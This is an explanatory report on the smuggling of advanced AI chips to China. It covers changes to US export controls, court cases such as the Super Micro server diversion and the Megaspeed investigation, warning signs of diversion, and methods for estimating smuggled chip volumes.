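# AI chip smuggling to China: estimating its scale, enforcing the export controls, and its place in compute governance research

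## What the chip controls forbid and who enforces them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. An advanced AI chip here means a processor for training or running large AI models that is powerful enough to fall under the US controls. Nvidia, the leading supplier, designs the H100 and H200 (its Hopper generation), the B200 and B300 (Blackwell) and the newer Rubin chips. Its American rival AMD designs the MI325X. Some controlled chips reach China anyway, through shell companies, resellers and data centres in third countries. Diversion means moving a controlled chip away from the declared or authorised buyer, place or use. Smuggling is diversion that brings the chip physically into a country it may not enter. Officials, think tanks and journalists try to work out how many chips reach China this way and how to stop them. Each attempt depends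 on what the rules forbade at the time, because the rules have changed often.

### Why governments control chips

Compute governance is the study and practice of steering AI development through the computing hardware it needs. The reasons for focusing on hardware are mostly practical. Anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can send it abroad in minutes, but chips have to travel as freight, and a serious developer needs a great many of them. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that a frontier laboratory needs thousands or even tens of thousands of chips. A few firms dominate the market, so a requirement at the point of sale covers most of it. Inspectors can also count chips, and because a large cluster needs thousands, checking a small random sample would be enough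 to detect smuggling on that scale.

When CNAS published the paper in October 2023, the US government had no reliable way to know where exported chips were supposed to be.

The controls cover all of China, not only its armed forces. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties commercial AI firms so closely to the military that sanctions on military buyers alone would not work.

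### Licences, lists and the reach of US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Its main instrument is the licence, a permission to send a controlled item to a given destination or user. How strict a licence requirement is depends on how BIS reviews applications. An applicant should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under case-by-case review. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

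US export controls also apply outside the United States. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the phrase "the law follows the goods" to explain why foreign resellers are liable too. The controls cover re-exports from one foreign country to another, transfers within a foreign country, and many chips made outside the United States, which stay under US law after a foreign firm builds them into servers. A Malaysian company therefore needs a US licence to forward a server with an H100 to Shenzhen, even if neither the company nor the server has ever been in the United States. If it ships without one, BIS can impose a civil penalty by its own decision. The Justice Department handles criminal cases and has to indict the suspect and, if he is abroad, obtain his extradition.

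### The rules since 2022

BIS issued the first general controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and items for making semiconductors, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The 2022 test covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data quickly with other chips, so a designer could avoid the rule by reducing this interconnect bandwidth. On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion and added a large number of companies to the Entity List, according to *Access Alert*, a briefing by the consultancy Access Partnership. The 2023 rules also barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, a phrase whose meaning BIS and industry now dispute.

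Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with these limits, and it sold well in China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 too, so a chip that could legally enter China without one in March was contraband in May. The department lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of smuggling through 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, treats April to July as a separate period because the US restriction raised the incentive to smuggle.

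In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader scheme that sorted countries into tiers and required licences worldwide. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In August the White House went further and announced a deal under which Nvidia and AMD could sell chips in China if they gave the government 15% of the sales, as the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025) reported.

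The largest relaxation followed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and the MI325X to China for a 25% fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in force from 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review. The rule caps the total processing performance (TPP) of eligible chips, at 21,000 according to JD Supra (2026), a legal news service. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 (15,832) and the MI325X (20,919) fall under the limit, while the B200 (36,000) exceeds it.

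The permission came with conditions, which Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists as independent testing in the United States, screening procedures at the Chinese buyer, and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. The government collects its 25% as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The easing applies only to exports from the United States. Re-exports from other countries still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's client note. An H200 in China may therefore have been shipped legally from the United States to an approved buyer or smuggled in from a country such as Singapore without a licence, so anyone counting smuggled H200s has to know how each one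 arrived.

The permission had less effect than either side of the argument had expected. China restricted imports of the H200, and by November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter the mainland. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips had already reached China. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred throughout.

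Two days later, on 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule took effect. It restricts renting computing power to Chinese companies through data centres abroad and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS justified this requirement by the risk of diversion. Sales to users with an American parent company are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. These were the rules in early December 2026, when several bills for tighter controls were before Congress.

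### From Nvidia to the data centre

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that will run them. Others go first to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, which mount the chips in complete machines. Still others go through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics as the main ones, and explain that distributors rarely deal with end customers and instead supply resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. The chips end up in a data centre, whose operator may use the machines or rent them out.

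Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company by pointing to the length of this chain when the Senate Banking Committee questioned him on 3 December 2026. He conceded that smugglers had brought computers with Nvidia chips into China, but attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

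Once a distributor or reseller has sold the chips on, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens next unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A "red flag", meaning a sign that something about the buyer or the order is wrong, obliges the seller to inquire, and BIS guidance forbids sellers to "self-blind" by avoiding information they could have had. A seller who makes honest inquiries and receives convincing forgeries is therefore not responsible for the diversion that follows, but one who sees the warning signs and ships anyway may be. There is a wide range of cases between these two in which a prosecutor must show what a sales department suspected,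 and most of the argument over Nvidia's own conduct is about such cases.

The November 2026 rule shifts some of this burden to the seller. A supplier to a foreign data centre must now obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the operator does not supply enough information, the rule presumes that the seller has "knowledge" until the seller resolves the doubt. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this diligence "two layers deep". By contrast, the licence requirement for the five countries depends on the destination, so a sale to an independent Malaysian reseller needs a licence whatever the seller believes about the reseller.

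### Four sources of computing power

A Chinese developer can get computing power from smuggled chips, licensed purchases, remote access or Chinese-made chips. Public debate often fails to distinguish these sources, although they fall under different laws and leave different evidence.

Smuggled chips are those brought into China without the required licence. Bringing them in violates the export controls, but selling them within China is not illegal there, as Epoch AI notes, which is why reporters can find vendors who advertise them. Licensed purchases, such as those of H200s in 2026, also bring American chips into China, but with BIS's approval and a record of the transaction.

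With remote access, a developer rents time on machines in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for instance, and sends its work over the network, so no chip moves. For years BIS advised that its regulations did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and an industry grew up in Southeast Asia on that understanding. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the data centre gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Data centres already above this threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The rule's text does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them.

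BIS also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since October 2023, on the ground that a chip in Malaysia which serves a Chinese customer was always "for an entity" in China. Morrison Foerster call the agency's assertions about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds an awkward fact, that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law giving it authority over remote access, which it would hardly have needed if the authority was already there. The dispute affects how many past violations there were. It does not affect the number of smuggled chips, since rented chips stay where they are, and Epoch AI's estimate leaves them out. (The same publication, from April 2026, describes foreign cloud access as generally permitted, which the new rule has overtaken.)

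The United States targets chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei further up the supply chain, through controls on chip-making equipment and on foreign foundries that manufacture Chinese designs. The November rule narrowed the grounds on which these foundries may treat a chip as uncontrolled.

In practice, remote access can turn into smuggling. A data centre in Malaysia could rent a server to Chinese customers for a year, and the server could then be shipped to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* mentions research that found numerical "fingerprints" of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of leading Chinese models. If the finding holds, the developers used chips that they could not lawfully import, but it would not show whether those chips were smuggled, because a Blackwell rented in Malaysia would presumably leave the same fingerprints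 as one smuggled into China.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

Chips vary widely in computing power, so researchers convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI bases the unit on dense 8-bit operations per second, where "dense" means the count excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros.

The legal TPP figures allow a rough conversion between chips. An H100's TPP of 15,832, divided by 8 bits, gives 1,979 trillion operations per second, and a B200's 36,000 gives 4,500 trillion. By this measure, one B200 equals 4,500 / 1,979, or about 2.27 H100e.

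The largest case in Epoch AI's database, an alleged diversion of Super Micro servers, involves about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If the other half were H100s or H200s, the sum is

40,000 × 1 + 40,000 × 2.27 ≈ 131,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates the case at about 141,000 H100e, which on the same assumption implies that each B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. The difference of 10,000 H100e may come from a higher speed rating for the B200 or a different mix of chips in the other half of the shipment, and neither would require a different chip count. Epoch AI converts 400 older A100s into only 126 H100e, less than a third of an H100 each.

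The H100e unit measures only arithmetic speed, so an H200 counts as one H100e, although its larger memory makes it better than an H100 for running big models.

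## How chips leave the legal supply chain

Analysts trace a smuggling route through five stages: someone buys the chips, declares a destination for them, passes them to another firm, brings them into China and sells them there. The early stages are well documented because the buyer has to place an order and pay through a bank, and American prosecutors can demand records from both the seller and the bank. Prosecutors have no such power over a data centre in Shanghai, so the records usually end before anyone in China switches the chips on. In most known cases, the public knows who bought the chips but not who runs them.

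Some of the claims are also better established than others. A defendant who pleads guilty admits the crime in court, while an indictment is only an accusation, though one that prosecutors expect to prove at trial. Journalists often rely on anonymous sources, and the companies in their stories usually deny the main claim. A single case can include all of these, so anyone who takes a number from it has to check whether a defendant admitted it, prosecutors alleged it or journalists reported it, and whether the company denies it.

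### The Super Micro servers

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges that three men conspired to send American AI servers to China. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Most of what the public knows about the route comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The indictment does not name the company, but Super Micro has acknowledged that the case concerns its people.

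Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers whose customers were in China, and that they directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers in the firm's own name. If this is right, the scheme began inside the seller. A seller's checks on its customers only work if its managers want accurate answers, and these two managers were allegedly helping the customer deceive their colleagues.

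The declared destination was Company-1 itself, and the defendants and the firm's executives allegedly prepared false records to show that it would use the servers. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment, reports that Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits when the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1 to control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

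The servers often went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Up to this point, each shipment looked like an ordinary sale. A logistics company then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to export them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of them reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that "massive quantities" went there over the whole period, but give no total. News reports have tended to merge the two figures. AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, for example, says prosecutors allege that at least $2.5 billion in technology "was moved". An estimate that counts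 every server Company-1 bought is almost five times as large as one that counts only the $510 million worth.

The true figure is probably well above $510 million. The Justice Department alleges that the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, or non-working replicas, where Company-1 claimed to store its purchases, and that the real servers had already left for China. At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight advanced chips, 2,000 missing servers would come to $600 million. However, in a second version of the release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official refers only to "hundreds of servers". The trial may settle which count is closer.

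The dummies had to pass at least two inspections. Super Micro's own auditors visited a rented warehouse in August 2025. In December the Commerce Department sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, a type of end-use check (a government visit to confirm that the declared user has an exported item). Before that visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker unboxed the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, stuck them onto the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The serial numbers on the dummies would therefore have matched the sales records if an inspector had compared them.

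Who received the real servers is much less certain. On 8 May 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, identified Company-1 as OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was among the end customers. Alibaba denied this, telling Reuters that it had no business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that banned Nvidia chips had never run in its data centres. If Bloomberg is right about OBON, the company's link to the national AI initiative gave it a believable reason to order thousands of servers.

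Company accounts can add to the court record. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculated that about 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company. At that share, purchases of $2.5 billion imply total revenue of about $50 billion. The small share also helps explain why outsiders did not notice, because American accounting rules generally require a listed company to disclose a customer only if it brings in 10% or more of revenue.

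On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea establishes that a conspiracy existed and that he joined it, but not that Liaw or Chang played the roles prosecutors allege. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court when Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reported Sun's plea. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, maintains that the three men deceived the company, and in August the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

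Liaw's trial was due to begin in November 2026 but has reportedly moved to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. The new date comes from a single article, Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company spun off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. The suspicion against it rests on an open investigation and on reporting based on trade records, mostly by Bloomberg. Nobody has admitted anything, and prosecutors had not charged anyone as of late November 2026.

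Bloomberg counted about 136,000 Nvidia processors that Megaspeed had imported, but about 50,000 of them (37%) were missing from Nvidia's catalogue. Bloomberg also put the value of the company's Nvidia purchases at $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. If that sum covers the same 136,000 processors, each cost about $34,000, a believable price for an advanced chip with its share of a server. This gives some support to the rough size of the import count, although both figures come from the same reporting and so aren't independent.

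The gap of 50,000 chips could have causes other than smuggling. Some chips may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre when Nvidia made its catalogue. Megaspeed may have sold others to a company that could lawfully own them, or Nvidia may not have covered every site. A server that crosses two borders in the region can also be counted twice in customs data. Megaspeed could largely remove the suspicion by producing serial numbers and locations for the missing processors. If it can't, a large part of them may be in China, and the case would then be more than half the size of the alleged Super Micro diversion, which Epoch AI puts at about 80,000 chips.

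Even the hardware that is accounted for seems to have largely served Chinese customers. NextShark reports that Megaspeed rented a good deal of it to Alibaba. Because this is remote access, it should not be counted as smuggling.

Selling chips to Megaspeed may still have been illegal, depending on who owns the company. Since 17 November 2023, the restriction on chips for Chinese companies abroad has also covered any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). So if Megaspeed still had a Chinese parent after that date, every unlicensed sale to it broke the rules, even if the chips never left Malaysia. This is why the investigation covers both the firm's ownership structure and the whereabouts of its chips, according to Eastland and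 Diaz's Bloomberg report, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. These are separate questions, because Megaspeed could have broken the law on ownership without smuggling any chips.

The Commerce and Justice departments gave a rare account of their Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) summarises. They opened the investigation in 2024. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

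On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms to the Entity List. The six are Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand) (The Free Press Journal, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*). A Commerce official told reporters that all of them had some link to Megaspeed (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Bloomberg identified Apex as a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which called the listing "erroneous" and denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips.

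BIS can list a firm without proving that it smuggled anything. BIS said it listed these companies because there was a "significant risk" that they were involved in diversion or would become involved. The listing alone is therefore not enough to count Megaspeed as a confirmed case of smuggling.

People also disagree about how much the listing restricts. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. He argued that the listing would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. BIS spokesman Thomas Wackman rejected this reading, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

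BIS seems to have the stronger argument on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that a separate rule already brings these chips under US law worldwide. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also covered sales to Megaspeed, and the listing adds a presumption of denial. McGuire's objection could still apply to less powerful foreign-made hardware.

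A listing can only stop new purchases, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The Malaysian government plans to tell data centres in the country not to host or serve any of the seven firms, which may matter more for chips already in the region.

Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry gave it no reason to believe anyone had diverted the chips. That statement is hard to assess without knowing how Nvidia compiled its catalogue, and Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed when it made the statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has publicly asked whether Nvidia made a "robust effort" to prevent leakage.

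### Shell companies, false labels and the market in China

The smaller cases are often better documented, because some have ended in guilty pleas. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in autumn 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export between October 2024 and May 2025. The case covers $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes US attorney Nicholas Ganjei describing Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources". Companies and people with ties to China, including a logistics firm in Hong Kong, wired more than $50 million for the purchases.

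On 12 November 2024 Hsu flew from Houston to North Carolina to inspect chips at the supplier, and then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The goods left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong without a licence, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. On 24 February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta.

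Here too, the headline figure of $160 million is more than the value of the chips that got through. Ganjei said that agents had seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and kept about $100 million more from going overseas. He did not make clear whether this $100 million is part of the $160 million. If it is, no more than about $60 million worth left the country, and counting the full $160 million as smuggled would overstate the amount by a factor of at least 2.7.

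Prosecutors in the same investigation accuse two more men of trying to mislabel chips bound for China. The men allegedly have ties to the Hong Kong logistics firm behind Hsu's payments. They have been charged but not convicted, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025).

Prosecutors allege a similar pattern in other American cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* concerns four US residents who allegedly gave false destinations for Nvidia chips and took payment from China. In the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, three defendants allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand.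 They are charged with conspiracy, and an attempted purchase does not add to the number of chips in China. Constantin notes that in early October 2026 prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, but lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods are. The case involved about $390 million of servers, some from Super Micro and Dell. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia and that investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. The charges concern a false declaration at the second stage of the route and do not show that the servers reached China,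 although commentators often cite the case as if they did.

A Financial Times investigation of July 2025 is the best public source on the last two stages, arrival and resale. The newspaper reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. Its reporters used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew of the deals, and found distributors selling ready-to-install racks of B200s to suppliers of Chinese data centres. Nvidia responded that it had no evidence of diversion, and that data centres built from smuggled products were a losing proposition because it provides service and support only for authorised products.

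The $1 billion figure comes from press reports, and outsiders cannot check the contracts behind it. The Super Micro indictment, filed eight months later, makes it somewhat more credible by alleging that $510 million worth of servers took the same route in the same spring. But some of the servers that reporters found on sale in China may be the ones that prosecutors traced out of Southeast Asia, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

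### Warning signs

Several signs recur across these schemes, and some are much stronger evidence of smuggling than others. But all of these schemes came to light, so the signs are those of smugglers who made mistakes or had bad luck. A smuggler who paid from the right bank account and rented a real data centre might show none of them.

Transit through Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand is the weakest of these warning signs. It appears in almost every smuggling case, but many legal shipments also go there, and flagging all of them would make the few illegal ones hard to find. A young company with a Chinese past, such as Megaspeed, deserves a closer look because of its ownership alone, though its ownership is not evidence of where its chips are.

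The source of the money is a better guide, because an outside party that pays for a buyer's chips is probably the real customer. Hao Global had almost no assets of its own and spent tens of millions of dollars that came from China and Hong Kong. Prosecutors in the Florida case also allege payments from China. An honest buyer may well borrow, but it can usually name the lender and explain what the lender gets in return.

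Shipping papers and packaging can also reveal a scheme. The papers for Hsu's shipments described the goods as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers", and Company-1's logistics firm allegedly moved its servers into unmarked boxes. There is little commercial reason to take a machine worth several hundred thousand dollars out of its maker's packaging just before a long journey. But these signs appear after the sale, when only a freight company or a customs officer is likely to see them.

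The sign to watch for inside the seller is a manager who works to get a compliance hold lifted. Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have noticed a problem with Company-1, since they stopped shipments and ordered audits. Their efforts allegedly failed because Chang, whose office was selling to Company-1, had a say in who audited it and what the auditors saw.

Timing can also help identify diversion. Company-1's purchases of $2.5 billion over two years average about $24 million a week. The $510 million that prosecutors trace to China went there in roughly three weeks, or about $170 million a week, seven times the average. Washington had begun to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and buyers who expect further restrictions have reason to hurry. Since this is also true of honest buyers, a surge is stronger evidence of diversion when the customer has nowhere to put the machines.

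That last point is probably the most useful, because it is hard to fake. Thousands of AI servers need a building with a very large electricity supply, and a buyer who has one can show the power contract and the machines running. Company-1 allegedly invented leases. In December 2025, after two years of buying, it was still presenting its servers to a federal inspector as boxes in a rented warehouse. AI chips lose value quickly as newer generations arrive, so an honest owner who has spent billions of dollars on them can't afford to leave them in their packaging.

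## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

No one has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from reported sellers and diversions. They have to choose what to count, which evidence to start from, how to correct for false allegations and undetected smuggling, and what to do when two methods give different answers. Some of these choices change the total by more than the published estimates differ.

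### Chips or computing power, one year or several

The two best-known estimates are close for 2024, the year they both cover. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled that year. Epoch AI's estimate is 169,000, about a fifth higher. Epoch's total of about 660,000 is not directly comparable with the CNAS figure, because it covers two years, through 2025, and is measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than chips.

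The choice of unit matters most for 2025, when smugglers had begun to move Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes that Blackwells were about half of that year's smuggled chips, and each counts as roughly 2.5 H100e. The average chip then counts as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 H100e, so 280,000 chips come to 490,000 H100e, close to the published 480,000. Someone planning warehouse inspections needs the number of physical chips, while someone asking what Chinese developers could train needs the total in H100e.

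An annual estimate is better for judging whether enforcement is working, while a cumulative one, minus any hardware that has broken, shows how much has accumulated in China. Epoch's total is cumulative, but its database of cases excludes attempts known to have failed and covers only 2024 and 2025. The amount smuggled before then was probably too small to matter.

### What researchers expected in 2023

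Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected hundreds of controlled chips to enter China that year, with a 95% interval from 25 to 5,000. A few weeks later, in the first CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald also gave a best guess of hundreds of chips, and plausibly the low thousands. Reports from Shenzhen at the time described a market in small quantities, which independent traders seemed to run without much help from the state.

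Fist and Grunewald also expected smuggling to grow. They thought the Chinese state, companies and armed forces would want more chips as AI systems became more capable. Because the export rules set a fixed performance limit, each new generation of chips would widen the gap between what Chinese buyers could get legally and what everyone else could buy. The world's stock of controlled chips would also grow, giving smugglers more to divert. Fist and Grunewald thought smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they made a concerted effort.

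The early forecasts were right about the direction but probably far too low on the size. Grunewald and Fist recalled in 2025 that they had given a 50% chance to more than 12,500 chips being smuggled in 2024 if a smuggling effort took place. Their new median was 11 times as high. Grunewald and Aird had forecast 5,500 chips for 2025, with a 95% interval from 150 to 200,000, assuming that smugglers aimed for large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures. Epoch's later median for 2025, 280,000 chips, is above that interval, though it is itself an estimate and can't prove the forecast wrong.

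The forecast was low partly because of a general sense that smuggling in bulk is harder than it looks. That intuition deserves less weight now that prosecutors allege that half a billion dollars' worth of servers reached China in three weeks.

### Counting sellers in China

The resale method estimates the number of smuggled chips from sales in the Chinese market, where sellers advertise openly. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year.

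Grunewald and Fist based their estimate of the number of vendors mainly on a July 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, which found about 70 distributors advertising controlled Nvidia chips online and verified 25 of them. Some of the 70 may have had nothing to sell, and some traders may have run several online shops. Other vendors, especially those with large quantities, may never have advertised. Grunewald and Fist therefore used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 vendors, which runs from about half to about double the Journal's count.

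Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. The press reports collected for the estimate imply an average of about 200 chips a year, but single deals involved 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The estimate uses a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times to show how widely the totals spread. The middle of the spread is easy to approximate by hand. When an estimate could be off by a factor, such as half or double, the natural midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

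vendors: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5

chips per vendor: √(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565

total for 2024: 75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips

The published median is higher, at about 140,000, mainly because the model includes another smuggling route. In this route, smugglers set up a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia, order in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the order on to China. Grunewald and Fist assume one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 63,000 chips.

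The authors gave a 75% chance that small resellers were the only major route in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes were in use, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong. In hindsight 20% seems low, because the largest alleged diversions ran through companies that claimed to be building or running data centres, and one of those companies had begun buying from Super Micro in 2024.

The width of the interval can be worked out by hand too. Epoch AI reads the range of 204 to 12,000 as a 95% interval. Narrowed to 90%, it puts sales per vendor within a factor of 5.5 of the midpoint in either direction, while the vendor count is within a factor of 2. Independent factors combine through the squares of their logarithms:

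√((ln 5.5)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 1.84, and e^1.84 ≈ 6.3

Dividing and multiplying 118,000 by 6.3 gives a range from about 19,000 to 745,000 chips. The simulation's interval is 17,000 to 772,000. Nearly all of this width comes from uncertainty about sales per vendor. Even if the number of vendors were known exactly, the range would still run from about 21,000 to 650,000. Real sales ledgers from a few traders would therefore improve the estimate far more than further searches of Chinese shopping sites.

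The low end of the sales range, 204 chips a year per vendor, is the average in the press reports. If the average vendor sold that many, 75 vendors would have sold about 15,000 chips in 2024, roughly a tenth of the published median. Grunewald and Fist justify the higher range by pointing to very large single deals in the same reports and arguing that the press probably missed bigger operations. Both arguments are reasonable, since a handful of big traders could easily outsell all the others. But the evidence for those traders is a few interviews with people who had a reason to exaggerate their supply.

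The authors also searched three Chinese websites themselves and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applied to all the listings, this gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips.

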